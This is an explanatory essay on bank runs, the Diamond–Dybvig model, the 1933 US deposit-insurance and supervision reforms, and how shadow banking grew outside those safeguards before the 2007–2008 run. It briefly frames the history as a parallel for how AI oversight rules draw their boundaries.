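# Bank-run safeguards, the shadow-banking run of 2007–2008, and the parallel with AI oversight

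## Bank runs and the safeguards built in the 1930s

A bank run is a rush by a bank's short-term creditors to withdraw their money because each expects the others to. Runs spread across the United States between 1930 and 1933, thousands of banks closed, and Congress responded with federal deposit insurance, wider supervision of banks and easier access to central-bank loans. With these protections in place, the country went 75 years after 1933 without a serious bank run, according to Stokey and Lucas (2011) in *Liquidity Crises*. They describe September 2008 as a kind of bank run on investment banks, which were securities firms that borrowed in the markets instead of taking insured deposits. By their account, commercial banks had no runs in that crisis, and their checking deposits grew.

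The safeguards worked for the kind of institution they covered, but the run of 2007–2008 happened at other kinds. Why that happened is primarily a question about finance, but it also bears on the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), where lawmakers have tied rules to today's large developers, the amount of computation used to train a model, and the model's public release.

### What makes a bank fragile

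A bank borrows from depositors, who can withdraw their money at any time, and makes hard-to-sell loans that households and businesses repay over years. Economists call this maturity transformation. It is useful because depositors seldom all need cash on the same day. Stokey and Lucas explain that a person acting alone would have to keep enough cash for the worst possible week of bills, while a bank with many customers can keep close to the average amount needed and invest the rest.

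Suppose a bank has 10 in cash and 90 in loans, funded by 90 in deposits and 10 in owners' capital. If borrowers default and the loans turn out to be worth 75, the bank has 85 in assets against 90 in debts. It is insolvent and cannot repay depositors in full, however long they wait. If every loan is good but depositors ask for 30 today, the bank is illiquid. It has enough assets to repay everyone eventually, but only 10 in cash to pay them now.

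Illiquidity can turn into insolvency. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) defines an asset as illiquid when selling it today brings in less than the present value of what it will pay later. If our bank can get only 60 cents on the dollar for its loans in a hurry, it has to sell about 33 in loans to raise the missing 20. That leaves about 57 in loans against 60 in remaining deposits. The bank was solvent before the run but no longer is, so the depositors who rushed to withdraw were right to do so.

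### The Diamond–Dybvig model

The standard account of this problem is Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), which models a bank that a run can destroy even though its investments carry no risk. In a later article, Diamond works through the model numerically.

One hundred people each have 1 to invest. The only investment pays 2 if they hold it for two periods and returns the original 1 if they sell after one. Twenty-five of them will need their money after the first period, and the other 75 can wait. Nobody knows at the start which group they will be in, and nobody else can verify it afterwards, so an insurer could not sell a policy against needing cash early. Someone who invests alone has a one-quarter chance of getting 1 and a three-quarters chance of getting 2.

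A bank can offer a deal with a smaller gap between early and late payouts. It takes in the 100, buys the long investment, promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws after the first period and divides what is left among those who stay. If only the 25 people with urgent needs withdraw, the bank sells assets worth 32 to pay them 1.28 each. The remaining 68 doubles to 136, which gives each of the 75 who waited about 1.81.

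On average, the bank deposit pays slightly less than investing alone (1.68 against 1.75). People who dislike risk still prefer it because it pays more to those who need their money early. Diamond measures the benefit of consuming an amount *c* as 1 − 1/*c*, so each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before. At the best split, one more unit paid early is worth as much as the two units it would have become later. Under this formula, the late payment is then √2 times the early one, so the bank pays 1.28 early or 1.81 late. The expected benefit is 0.391, compared with 0.375 without the bank.

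The problem arises when the 75 patient depositors consider what the others will do. If a fraction *f* of all depositors withdraws early, each person who waits gets 2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*). The formula gives these payouts for different numbers of early withdrawals:

| Depositors who withdraw early | Assets the bank must sell | Payment to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.0 | 1.81 |
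| 40 | 51.2 | 1.63 |
| 56 | 71.7 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 73.0 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 89.6 | 0.69 |
| 79 | all 100, and still short | 0 |

A patient depositor does better by waiting unless they expect more than 56.25 percent of depositors to withdraw. In that case, they do better by taking 1.28 now, if the bank still has it. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. If everyone expects 25 withdrawals, there will be 25, and if everyone expects a run, there will be one, even though the bank's investments are equally good in both cases. Diamond argues that a run needs a signal that nearly all depositors see and know the others have seen, because moving from one outcome to the other takes a large shift in beliefs. A newspaper story could trigger a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, since they might still expect other people to act on it.

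A bank can defend itself against a run by announcing that it will pay the first 25 people in line and then close the window, which is called suspension of convertibility. Anyone who waits is then sure of 1.81, so patient depositors have no reason to hurry. This works well if the bank knows that exactly 25 people will need cash. If the number varies, closing the window shuts out some people with real needs. Diamond and Dybvig prove that in this case a bank that serves customers in the order they arrive can't achieve the best outcome with any contract it offers on its own.

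Deposit insurance does better. The government promises that depositors will get what the bank owes them however many others withdraw. A patient depositor then chooses between 1.28 today and 1.81 later, so waiting is always better and a run cannot start. In the simple version of the model, the insurance costs nothing, because the government never has to honor a promise that people believe. People believe it because the government can raise taxes afterward, whereas a private insurer would have to hold large reserves beforehand. A central bank could serve much the same purpose as a lender of last resort, lending to solvent firms when private lenders withdraw. But its lending is usually discretionary, and depositors who doubt that the loan will come may still run.

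It is less clear how many actual runs looked like this. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses historical newspapers to identify 4,049 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Strong banks did suffer runs, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, which fits the model. But a run typically led to failure only if the bank was already weak. Strong banks survived by getting help from other banks or new capital, showing the public that they were sound, or suspending withdrawals. *Failing Banks* (2026), also by Correia, Luck and Verner, covers most commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and finds that simple measures from published accounts predicted failures well. Liberty Street Economics (2024), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed why depositors had not run sooner, with inattentiveness as a possible explanation.

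Some of this depends on how a run is defined. *Bank Failures* (2026), for example, classes a failure as involving a run when more than 7.5 percent of deposits left immediately beforehand, but slow withdrawals from a failing bank could also meet that threshold. Still, given the evidence, panic alone is unlikely to have brought down large numbers of healthy banks. Deposit insurance remains useful because strong banks also faced runs, and surviving one could mean denying depositors their money. But insurance without any check on weak banks would probably have left much of the problem in place.

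### The panics of 1930–1933

Bank failures were common well before the Depression. An average of more than 600 banks failed each year between 1921 and 1929, according to a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which has insured deposits since 1934. Most were small and rural, and the prevailing view was that the banking system was stronger without them.

The country already had a lender of last resort, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which Congress had created in 1913 partly to get cash to banks in a panic. But membership was voluntary for state-chartered banks. When the crisis began in November 1930, just over 8,000 commercial banks belonged and nearly 16,000 did not, according to Richardson's *Banking Panics of 1930-31*. Nonmember banks kept most of their reserves on deposit at larger "correspondent" banks in the cities. Some of those reserves were checks still in the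 mail, which two banks counted at the same time. A country bank facing withdrawals had to ask its correspondent for cash, and many other banks might be asking the same correspondent that day.

This arrangement broke down when Caldwell and Company, a financial conglomerate based in Nashville, lost heavily in the securities markets and drained cash from the businesses it controlled. Its Bank of Tennessee closed on November 7, 1930. Affiliates in Knoxville and Louisville followed within ten days, and the failures spread through the correspondent networks until hundreds of banks had suspended operations. On December 11 the Bank of United States, the fourth-largest bank in New York City, closed after merger talks collapsed and its depositors rushed to withdraw.

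The Fed's regional banks responded differently, and the contrast is some of the best evidence on what lending can do. The Atlanta Fed considered itself responsible for the wider banking system. It sped up loans to members, encouraged them to lend on to nonmembers and rushed cash to towns with panics. The St. Louis Fed limited its lending and refused to help nonmembers. Richardson reports that the contraction slowed and recovery began in the Atlanta district, while hundreds of banks failed in the St. Louis district and lending fell. The two regions may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that taking a narrow view of which banks to help did harm. According to the FDIC history, Fed officials nationally were also less concerned about the failures of 1930 because most of the failed banks were nonmembers, for which they felt no responsibility.

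Historians disagree about how much this first panic mattered. Richardson treats the 1930 crisis as the point where an ordinary recession began to turn into the Great Depression. *Banking Panics (1930–1933)*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that the consensus in the early 2000s was that the panic was regional and had no perceptible national effects. According to the entry, 80 percent of the bank suspensions were in four of the twelve Fed districts.

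Britain left the gold standard on September 21, 1931, and foreigners who feared that the United States would be next began converting dollars into gold. Engemann's *Banking Panics of 1931-33* describes gold leaving the country while depositors withdrew currency from the banks. The New York Fed raised interest rates to keep gold in the country, but the Fed did not buy enough securities to replace the cash that banks were losing.

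In January 1932 Congress set up the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) to lend to banks and other firms, and by the end of the year it had authorized almost $900 million for more than 4,000 banks. Congress required the RFC to publish its borrowers' names from August, which may have made it less effective. Depositors saw a bank's name on the list as a sign of weakness, so many banks avoided borrowing. In terms of the Diamond–Dybvig model, publication gave every depositor the same signal at once.

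States then began to close their banks by decree, starting with Nevada in October 1932. Each closure made people in other states want their cash before their own banks closed. By March 4, 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt took office, every state had declared some form of bank holiday, and two days later Roosevelt closed the banks nationwide. About 4,000 banks never reopened. The FDIC counts around 9,100 suspensions and $1.3 billion in losses to depositors from 1930 through 1933.

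### What Congress built

The first step was to decide which banks could reopen. Under the Emergency Banking Act of March 9, 1933, each bank needed a license, from the Treasury if it belonged to the Federal Reserve System and from its state if it did not. Roosevelt explained the reopening schedule on the radio before the first banks opened on March 13. Public confidence rose and hoarding stopped well before deposits were insured.

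The Banking Act of June 16, 1933, often called Glass–Steagall after its sponsors, Senator Carter Glass and Representative Henry Steagall, brought permanent reform. Deposit insurance was its most disputed part, and it passed because the public supported it. Roosevelt opposed it, and Glass had opposed it for years. The president of the American Bankers Association called it "unsound, unscientific and dangerous." Critics pointed to state insurance schemes that had already collapsed. Maues's *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)* explains that small rural banks wanted deposit insurance, while large banks expected to end up paying for the small ones.

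Federal deposit insurance began on January 1, 1934 with a temporary fund that protected up to $2,500 for each depositor at a bank. The limit rose to $5,000 that July for most insured banks, and the Banking Act of 1935 kept that limit and made the insurance permanent. Banks paid for it through assessments on their deposits and had to submit to examinations. Licensed Fed members joined automatically, but the FDIC had only three months to examine the nonmember banks that applied. Of these 7,834 banks, it approved 83 percent and rejected 12 percent, and most of the rest were still undecided at the end of 1933. The fund opened with 90 percent of the country's commercial banks.

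Bank failures then became rare. Nine insured banks and 52 uninsured licensed banks suspended operations in 1934. *The 1930's*, an FDIC timeline, lists 26 failures of insured banks in 1935. The FDIC handled 370 failures from 1934 through 1941, an average of fewer than 50 a year.

Insurance doesn't fully explain the low number of bank failures in 1934. In its first annual report, the FDIC gave other reasons: the RFC had propped up many banks, the events of 1933 had weeded out the weak ones, and the economy was recovering. The number also leaves out more than 900 banks that never got a license after the holiday and went into receivership or liquidation in 1934. The stronger evidence for insurance is that the calm lasted long after those conditions had passed.

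Congress also banned interest on checking accounts and let the Fed cap the rates that member banks paid on other deposits, a rule that became known as Regulation Q. The theory was that competition for deposits pushed banks to make risky loans to cover the interest. The first cap, 3 percent from November 1933, was well above what most banks paid, according to EBSCO, so it changed little at first. In 1935 the FDIC gained the power to set ceilings for all insured banks. The caps came to matter a great deal decades later, when market rates rose above them.

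The act also separated commercial banking from investment banking and gave firms a year to choose between them. Commercial banks could take deposits and make loans, but they could no longer underwrite or deal in securities other than government bonds, and could draw no more than 10 percent of their income from securities. Investment banks could do securities business but could not share owners or directors with a commercial bank. Glass wanted to keep bank credit out of speculation, and Maues notes that hardly anyone objected at the time. The separation left securities firms outside the deposit insurance fund.

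Access to Fed lending widened less than one might expect after the experience of 1930. An act of February 1932 let member banks borrow against a broader range of assets. The Emergency Banking Act also let nonmember banks borrow from the Fed, but the Fed's Board objected and Congress allowed such loans for only a year. The permanent rules still favored members, although during this period the Fed also gained a separate emergency power to lend to other kinds of firms.

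### Moral hazard and the case for supervision

The most serious objection to deposit insurance was that it would remove the penalties for bad management. Economists call this problem moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when someone else bears the loss. Uninsured depositors have a reason to check what a bank does with their money, and to withdraw it or demand a higher interest rate if they are worried. When deposits are insured, depositors can skip this check, so the bank can make riskier loans, keep the profit if the loans are repaid, and leave much of the loss to the insurance fund if they are not.

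Stokey and Lucas use a 1978 analysis by John Kareken and Neil Wallace to show that competition makes the problem worse. A reckless insured bank can offer higher interest than a careful one, and depositors lose nothing by moving to it. The failed state schemes are some evidence that this happens in practice, though Maues also attributes their collapse to local banks having all lent to the same local economy.

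Diamond and Dybvig left risk-taking by insured banks out of their model, since their bank has only one riskless investment to choose. They acknowledged this and thought insurance would probably have to come with "some sort of bank regulation." They compared such rules to the conditions that bondholders write into a loan contract to stop the borrower from gambling with their money. The basic case for supervision is that once depositors stop watching the bank, someone else has to, and the insurer has the most to lose. Insurance can also leave some penalties in place, because paying the depositors does not require saving the bank's owners or managers. Stokey and Lucas consider regulating what insured banks may hold the only effective remedy, but they warn that such rules take away choices some depositors would prefer, which gives other firms much to gain by offering those choices in a new form.

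### The perimeter and its assumptions

Under the resulting bargain, a bank received privileges, including insurance, and in return accepted examination and limits on its business. Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang (2023), in *Fenceposts Without a Fence*, use the term "regulatory perimeter" for the legal line that such a bargain draws between the firms a set of rules covers and those it does not. After 1933 every insured bank had a federal supervisor, either the Fed, the FDIC or the Comptroller of the Currency, who oversees banks with national charters.

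Congress drew this line largely by legal form. Di Lucido and colleagues show that part of the definition was circular, because a bank was in essence an organization the law already recognized as a bank. Some provisions, such as the 1935 act's reference to "the business of receiving deposits," came closer to describing an activity. But nothing in banking law covered every firm that funded long-term assets with money its creditors could pull out at short notice. In the same years, Congress defined the scope of securities law by function, and that law has reached much further as a result. The legal scholar Morgan Ricks, quoted by Di Lucido and colleagues, calls the lack of a functional definition of money-like claims "the original sin of banking law."

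Deposit insurance was also designed to reassure households, since they were mostly the ones lining up outside banks in 1931. Every insured bank had to display a sign saying that its deposits were insured. But a $5,000 guarantee would do little to reassure a corporate treasurer or an investment fund with millions of dollars to place for a week.

The original permanent plan in the 1933 act would have gone further, covering the first $10,000 in full, 75 percent of the next $40,000 and half of everything above that. It never took effect, and the flat cap replaced it. Large deposits therefore stayed exposed even at insured banks, as Diamond and Dybvig noted in 1983. Claims other than deposits, such as short-term loans to a securities firm, had no insurance.

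The last assumption was that the institution at risk would hold a bank charter. Diamond and Dybvig, however, wrote that the danger "applies more generally, not simply to banks," and gave the example of a company that funds slow-paying investments with very short-term bonds. If each lender expects the others not to renew, it makes sense to refuse as well, even when the company would be solvent if everyone stayed. They concentrated on banks because banks held much of the short-term debt that companies issued, and because companies that sold commercial paper, a short-term IOU, often had to arrange a bank credit line large enough to repay it. They suggested that most of the economy's exposure to runs therefore passed through insured banks.

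## How bank-like funding grew outside the safeguards, and who noticed

When Diamond and Dybvig wrote in 1983, it was reasonable to think that most of the economy's exposure to runs was in insured banks. By the summer of 2007 that was no longer true. Companies without bank charters held a large stock of mortgages and other loans, and they funded them with debt that had no federal insurance and that lenders could refuse to renew within days or weeks. Economists now call this shadow banking, meaning maturity transformation outside chartered, insured banks.

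Some bank-like funding had always been outside the safeguards. According to *Why Shadow Banking Didn't Cause the Financial Crisis* (Michel, 2022), American companies have sold commercial paper since the early 1800s, and the Fed was using repos by 1917. A repo, or repurchase agreement, is a short-term loan that the borrower gets by selling a security and agreeing to buy it back at a set price. But after about 1970, a growing share of ordinary banking moved into markets like these, partly because the rules for banks gave people reasons to leave.

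### Why the business moved

In the 1970s, inflation pushed market interest rates well above Regulation Q's caps on what banks could pay depositors. By 1981, a three-month Treasury bill paid around 14 percent a year, while a commercial bank could pay no more than 5.25 percent on an ordinary savings account. A saver with $10,000 earned nearly $900 a year less by staying with the bank. Savers with less than that could not buy a Treasury bill directly, because the minimum purchase was $10,000.

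Money market funds gave these savers an alternative to bank accounts. These mutual funds invest their shareholders' cash in short-term debt and usually redeem shares at a fixed $1 each. To an investor, a fund looks much like a bank account that pays market interest, and many funds let people write checks. The first appeared in 1971. Gorton and Metrick report in *Regulating the Shadow Banking System* that the funds held only about $4 billion in the late 1970s but were growing by more than $2 billion a month in early 1979.

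In 1982 Congress let banks offer an account similar to a money market fund, with no interest ceiling, and it attracted $300 billion within three months. Most of the remaining interest caps were gone by 1986. Money market funds kept growing anyway, so Regulation Q can explain how they got started but not why they were still expanding 20 years later. Gorton and Metrick point to a cost advantage. Banks paid for deposit insurance, whereas a fund's promise of $1 a share cost it nothing, and investors may have come to see the two as equally safe because the funds almost always kept that promise. The law also barred banks from paying interest on business checking accounts, which gave companies another reason to put their cash elsewhere.

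The insurance limit was a bigger problem for companies. Before the crisis, deposit insurance covered $100,000 per account, and a large corporation might hold several hundred million dollars in cash. To insure $300 million, a treasurer would have needed accounts at 3,000 banks. In *Institutional Cash Pools and the Triffin Dilemma of the U.S. Banking System*, Pozsar (2011) argues that these large pools of cash explain much of the growth in shadow banking. Their managers wanted to limit their unsecured exposure to banks. They would have been content with short-term government-guaranteed securities, but there were too few of them, and shadow banking grew to meet the remaining demand.

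Repo was one of the substitutes. In an example Michel gives, a securities firm that hands over $1,000,000 in Treasury bonds might borrow $985,000 overnight. The 1.5 percent difference, called the haircut, protects the lender if the bonds lose value. If the borrower fails to buy the bonds back, the lender keeps them. For a corporate treasurer, holding a good bond as collateral was the closest thing to insurance on a deposit of that size. Bankruptcy law normally makes creditors wait while a court sorts out a failed firm's debts, but it exempts repo lenders, who can sell the bonds at once. Gorton and Metrick consider this exemption crucial to the market's growth.

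Repo borrowers needed a large supply of bonds to hand over as collateral, and securitization produced them. A lender would sell a batch of mortgages or car loans to a separate legal entity, which paid for them by issuing bonds. Holders of the senior bonds were paid first, and those bonds usually received the top credit rating, AAA. The lender often kept the bottom slice, which took the first losses. Securitization turned loans that a bank would once have held for decades into securities that a firm could pledge for cash by the next morning.

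Banks had their own reason to sell loans. Supervisors required them to fund part of every loan with capital, which is the owners' money and absorbs losses first. Capital costs more than deposits, and banks could hold much less of it if they sold the loans, or if they only promised to support the company that bought them. Rajan (2005), then research director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), pointed out in *The Greenspan Era* that selling loans did not necessarily make banks safer. He argued that banks tended to keep the riskiest slice of what they sold and used the room they had freed for loans that were even harder to sell.

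Turner, in *Shadow Banking and Financial Instability*, gives several measures of the shift, and they agree with Gorton and Metrick's on its general direction:

| Measure | 1980 | 2007 or 2008 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets of money market funds | $76.4 billion | $3.8 trillion | Gorton and Metrick |
| Loans funded off balance sheets, relative to loans funded on them | zero | over 60 percent | Gorton and Metrick |
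| Share of mortgages that stayed on bank balance sheets | 80 percent | 35 percent | Turner |
| Securitized credit relative to GDP | 6 percent | 50 percent | Turner |

It is hard to say how much each pressure contributed. Pozsar presents demand from cash pools as an alternative to the usual story, in which banks were mainly avoiding rules. Turner thinks the importance of that demand remains unclear. The two accounts are compatible, since one is about why investors bought this debt and the other is about why banks helped create it, but they lead to different remedies. If cash pools were the main cause, tighter capital rules would send the same money into another uninsured instrument, and issuing more short-term government debt might do more good.

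The safeguards clearly caused some of the migration. Regulation Q came out of the 1933 act and more or less created the first market for money funds. Capital rules exist largely because insured depositors stop watching their banks, so the profit in avoiding them by moving loans off the balance sheet was a side effect of insurance. The role of the insurance limit is more doubtful, because the large depositors it left unprotected would have looked for somewhere safe to keep their cash whatever Congress had done in the 1930s. Other causes, such as inflation, cheaper computing and the growth of professional asset management, had little to do with bank safeguards.

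The protections also seem to have made banks slow to respond. The Cato Institute's *Moving Beyond Ideology* describes Gorton's view that insurance and interest caps limited competition and made a bank charter profitable, so banks had little reason to innovate and outsiders innovated instead.

Non-bank lending grew less in Europe than in the United States. Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, notes that Europe mostly lacked Regulation Q and the other American features that had encouraged shadow banking, among them a mortgage market built around the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The assets of financial firms other than banks and similar institutions came to about 210 percent of GDP in the eurozone and 330 percent in the United States. Turner calls this measure very imperfect, and European banks were heavily involved in the American market, but the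 comparison suggests that national rules made a difference.

### How large it was by 2007

The best-known estimate, from *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2013), puts the gross liabilities of the American shadow banking system at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007. Traditional banks had liabilities of about $14 trillion that year.

They built the estimate from the Flow of Funds, the Fed's national accounts of who owes what to whom. The estimate adds up mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities, other debts of government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae, and short-term market borrowing without deposit insurance, including repos, commercial paper and money market fund shares.

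The gross total counts some money more than once. Suppose investors put $100 into a money market fund, the fund buys $100 of commercial paper, and the company that issued it uses the cash to buy $100 of mortgage bonds. Home buyers have borrowed $100, but the gross total can show $300. Pozsar and colleagues also calculate a smaller net figure that removes some of this overlap. Turner argues that the net figure is closer to how much credit shadow banks supplied, while the gross figure matters because someone at any link in the chain can refuse to renew a loan.

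Neither figure measures how much money could run. Many of the securities in the total were long-term bonds, which their owners could sell but could not cash in early. Only the short-term part was exposed to a run. It included roughly $2 trillion of commercial paper at its peak in July 2007, money market funds, which overlap with the commercial paper, and an unknown amount of repo. But the Flow of Funds also missed some shadow banks, and Turner cites a later estimate that would add $5 trillion for collateral that firms had pledged more than once. The $22 trillion is therefore good evidence that the market-based system had come to rival the banks in size, but not that it was one and a half times as exposed to runs.

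The shadow banking system was also connected to the traditional one. Banks originated many of the loans, owned some of the securities, and sold credit lines that were supposed to repay investors if a shadow bank could not renew its borrowing. Insurance companies sold guarantees against default. Pozsar and colleagues describe these private promises as stand-ins for the Fed's lending and the FDIC's insurance. The market presumed that shadow banks were safe because of these promises, which were reliable only if the firms that made them could pay.

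Banks had also come to rely less on deposits, which fell from a typical 95 percent of commercial banks' liabilities in the early 1970s to about 70 percent in early 2008, according to *Understanding the Risks Inherent in Shadow Banking* (Luttrell, Rosenblum and Thies, 2012).

Michel uses this overlap to argue against the whole conventional account. If much of the activity took place in or around chartered banks, Michel reasons, then bank regulators knew about it and approved it, so blaming unregulated firms is misleading. The point about regulators is fair, and it weakens any claim that shadow banking grew in secret. But a bank examiner who approves a credit line does not insure the investors who hold the commercial paper tied to it. Those investors could still lose money by waiting, so they had a reason to pull their money out before others did.

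### Earlier runs

Runs on uninsured short-term debt had happened before. Penn Central, a railroad, filed for bankruptcy in June 1970 with commercial paper outstanding, and investors became reluctant to renew other companies' paper too. The Fed told banks it would lend to them freely so they could lend to companies that had lost their funding. It also lifted the interest cap on some large deposits, which helped banks attract the cash leaving the commercial paper market. The trouble passed within weeks. Companies that sold commercial paper then relied more on bank credit lines to back it up, a practice Diamond and Dybvig later described.

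In 1994, the Community Bankers U.S. Government Money Market Fund lost money when interest rates rose, and its investors got back about 96 cents for each $1 share. The fund was small, with mostly institutional investors, and no wider run followed. Rajan mentioned several supposedly safe funds that took hidden risks in the early 1990s. In most such cases, the company managing the fund covered the loss, so investors never saw a price below $1.

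Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a much larger problem. It was a hedge fund, a private investment pool for institutions and wealthy people. It had borrowed many times its own capital, much of it through repo. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, LTCM's losses mounted, and its lenders faced the prospect of selling its positions into falling markets. The New York Fed called the lenders together in September, and 14 of them put in about $3.6 billion to take over the fund.

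In the same months, many borrowers could no longer sell commercial paper. Rajan described how banks replaced that funding. Companies drew on their bank credit lines, and banks with plenty of checking deposits could lend because nervous investors were moving cash into them. When the crisis ended, the companies repaid the banks and the money flowed back into commercial paper.

These episodes should have worried officials as much as they reassured them. They showed that lenders would run from uninsured debt, even when it was backed by collateral, but each time the damage stayed small because somebody with a sound balance sheet stepped in. Officials seem to have remembered the limited damage better than the runs. Geithner (2006), in *Hedge Funds and Derivatives and Their Implications for the Financial System*, told an audience in Hong Kong that in a crisis "U.S. investors now run to banks, not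 away from them." That was true in 1998, but it would hold in the future only if the banks were not themselves tied to whatever investors were running from.

### Warnings before 2007

In *Are Banks Special?*, Corrigan (1983) clearly described the weakness of money market funds. Corrigan, then president of the Minneapolis Fed, wanted to define a bank by its function, as any institution allowed to offer accounts whose balances customers can withdraw on demand at face value and transfer to other people. Such an institution would get deposit insurance and access to Fed loans, and would have to hold reserves. This would have partly filled the gap that Di Lucido and colleagues find in the law of the 1930s.

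The money funds were a borderline case. Corrigan noted that they had no capital or insurance and could not easily raise cash to pay departing shareholders while waiting for their assets to mature. But their check-writing made them a "look alike" for banks, and he suggested limiting the number of transfers or requiring the funds to hold reserves. Some funds were then buying private insurance, which Corrigan found ironic because it made them even more like banks.

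But Corrigan considered the risk of loss to the funds' shareholders small and did not forecast a run. Corrigan worried mainly about competition, the Fed's control over credit and who should be allowed to own a bank. Corrigan's definition would have excluded repos for technical reasons. Corrigan also doubted that banks were in decline. Figures in the essay's appendix suggested that banks had held their share of the domestic market over three decades, although foreign expansion and poor data made this hard to measure.

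Corrigan (2000) returned to the subject in *Are Banks Special?* just after Congress had passed a law removing most of what was left of the 1933 separation between commercial and investment banking. By then a managing director at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, he approved of how the law kept the full safety net for banks only. He still did not count money funds as banks because they could not guarantee payment at face value. He was right about the missing guarantee, which was also the reason their investors might run.

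By 1994, several economists had written about banking outside chartered banks. Gorton (1994) named the mismatch between the institution and the activity in his title, *Bank regulation when "banks" and "banking" are not the same*. Minsky (1994), in *Financial Instability and the Decline (?) of Banking*, observed that chartered banks were doing less and less of the two jobs that define banking, providing the means of payment and channeling money into investment, and expected the trend to continue. Fourteen years before the 2008 run on money funds, the Federal Reserve Board published a staff paper, *Avoiding runs in money market mutual funds* (1994), on whether recent reforms had reduced the potential for a crash.

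Rajan's warning is the most famous, partly because he delivered it to central bankers at a conference on Alan Greenspan's legacy. They met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005, when Greenspan was about to retire as Fed chairman. Rajan argued that financial development had made the world richer and probably also riskier.

The argument started from how investment managers are paid. A manager who does well attracts more new money than one who does badly loses, so managers have a reason to take more risk. The easiest risk to hide is one that rarely goes wrong. Someone who sells guarantees against default collects a steady premium for years and seems to earn more than other managers at no extra risk, until a borrower defaults. Managers also have a reason to copy each other, since they are unlikely to be fired for losing money when everyone else does. These habits reinforce each other in a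 boom, and low interest rates make both worse.

Rajan then asked whether banks would be able to supply cash in the next crisis as they had in 1998. They now needed to trade in markets to hedge their own complicated positions, and if investors doubted those positions, the deposits that banks would need to supply the cash might not arrive. Rajan saw a greater, though still small, chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" and suggested that supervision might have to extend beyond commercial and investment banks to hedge funds. He also proposed making managers keep part of their pay invested in the funds they ran.

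Rajan's speech was very good on whether banks could still act as a backstop, but it had much less on the debt that investors actually ran from. Rajan did not single out repo lending to investment banks or the companies that funded mortgages with commercial paper, and he mentioned money market funds only as an example of bad incentives. He also acknowledged that nobody would know whether the worries were serious until something tested the system.

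Kohn (2005), a Fed governor, gave the official reply in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, defending what he called the Greenspan doctrine. On this view, new financial products made the whole system better at absorbing shocks, because they let firms spread their risks and gave borrowers more places to borrow. Firms had good reasons to monitor the firms they dealt with, and government rules could weaken that monitoring by making people feel protected. Kohn also saw some value in having regulated and unregulated markets side by side, because this gave people a choice and kept regulation in check.

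Kohn had reasonable but limited evidence. Banks had kept lending between 2001 and 2003 even as stock prices collapsed and defaults rose. Output and inflation had been unusually steady for 20 years. Japan, the rich country with the worst financial troubles of the previous 15 years, had stuck to old-fashioned bank lending. Kohn also expected crises in markets to be easier to handle than crises in banks, since a central bank could cut interest rates and add cash without rescuing particular firms. He acknowledged that markets overshoot and that investors might be overestimating what central banks could do. But he treated two decades of calm as a sign that risk had fallen, while Rajan had argued that this kind of risk produces long periods of calm.

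Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed from 2003, is harder to classify. In *Perspectives on the U.S. Financial System* (2004), he described a system in "a period of considerable strength." In 2005, according to Central Banking's *NY Fed's Geithner says market risks have altered*, he asked whether changes in the financial system had made a general shortage of liquidity more or less likely. In another speech, published by the New York Fed, he warned that trouble at hedge funds and other non-banks could worsen market distress.

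In his Hong Kong speech of September 2006, Geithner explained that each lender to a hedge fund sees only part of the fund's positions and may rely on the others to do the checking. Risk models based on recent years probably understated the danger, because those years had been so calm. He also warned that forcing regulated firms to insure themselves against every possible risk would cause those risks "to migrate to other institutions." Banking had moved outside the safeguards in the same way, but Geithner raised the point mainly as a reason not to regulate too tightly.

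In February 2007, less than six months before the first run, *Liquidity and Financial Markets* (Geithner, 2007) described how a fall in prices can feed on itself. When a borrower's collateral loses value, the lender makes a margin call, which is a demand for more cash. A borrower without the cash has to sell assets, which pushes prices down again and leads to more margin calls. The lenders together make the danger worse even though each is acting sensibly.

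That is close to what happened in 2007 and 2008. Geithner, however, was thinking of hedge funds as the borrowers and investment banks as their lenders. In the speech, he did not discuss what would happen if the investment banks' own lenders left. He thought the best defense was to strengthen the capital and liquidity of the major institutions, and he judged these cushions "substantially stronger" than in the fairly recent past.

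The system as a whole had no common name until 2007, the year the run began. According to Pozsar and colleagues, the economist Paul McCulley coined the term "shadow banking" that year, and they adopted it although they found it somewhat pejorative. The lack of a name probably made it a little harder for people who wrote about commercial paper, money funds and hedge funds as separate subjects to notice that each depended on lenders who could withdraw their money at short notice.

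### Why so little happened

One explanation is that no agency was responsible for asking what would happen if money market funds stopped lending. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the funds and securities firms, mostly to protect investors, while bank supervisors looked at banks. Yet a single mortgage might pass from a bank to a special company that financed it by selling commercial paper to a money market fund. Even regulators examining a single firm could overlook the risk that its lenders would pull out. The SEC's liquidity tests for investment banks, for instance, assumed that lenders would keep renewing loans backed by good collateral.

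Another explanation is missing data. Gorton and Metrick found no comprehensive figures for the repo market even after the crisis. Pozsar (2014), in *Shadow Banking*, explains that the Fed's main measure of the money supply, M2, tracks households' money, most of it insured, whereas for institutional cash pools "money begins where M2 ends." The statistics therefore missed roughly the same money that deposit insurance didn't cover.

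Still, missing data is only part of the answer. The $22 trillion estimate came from accounts that the Fed already published, so anyone there could have seen how fast non-bank borrowing was growing. The missing figures were the detailed ones, such as who lent to whom, for how long and at what haircut. Geithner considered collecting the positions of major funds, which would have supplied some of these details, but rejected the idea. He called such transparency "unachievable," because positions changed too quickly and nobody could have judged from them whether the risks were excessive. He may have been right about daily trading positions, but the size and maturity of investment banks' short-term debts would have been much easier to collect and more useful for spotting a run.

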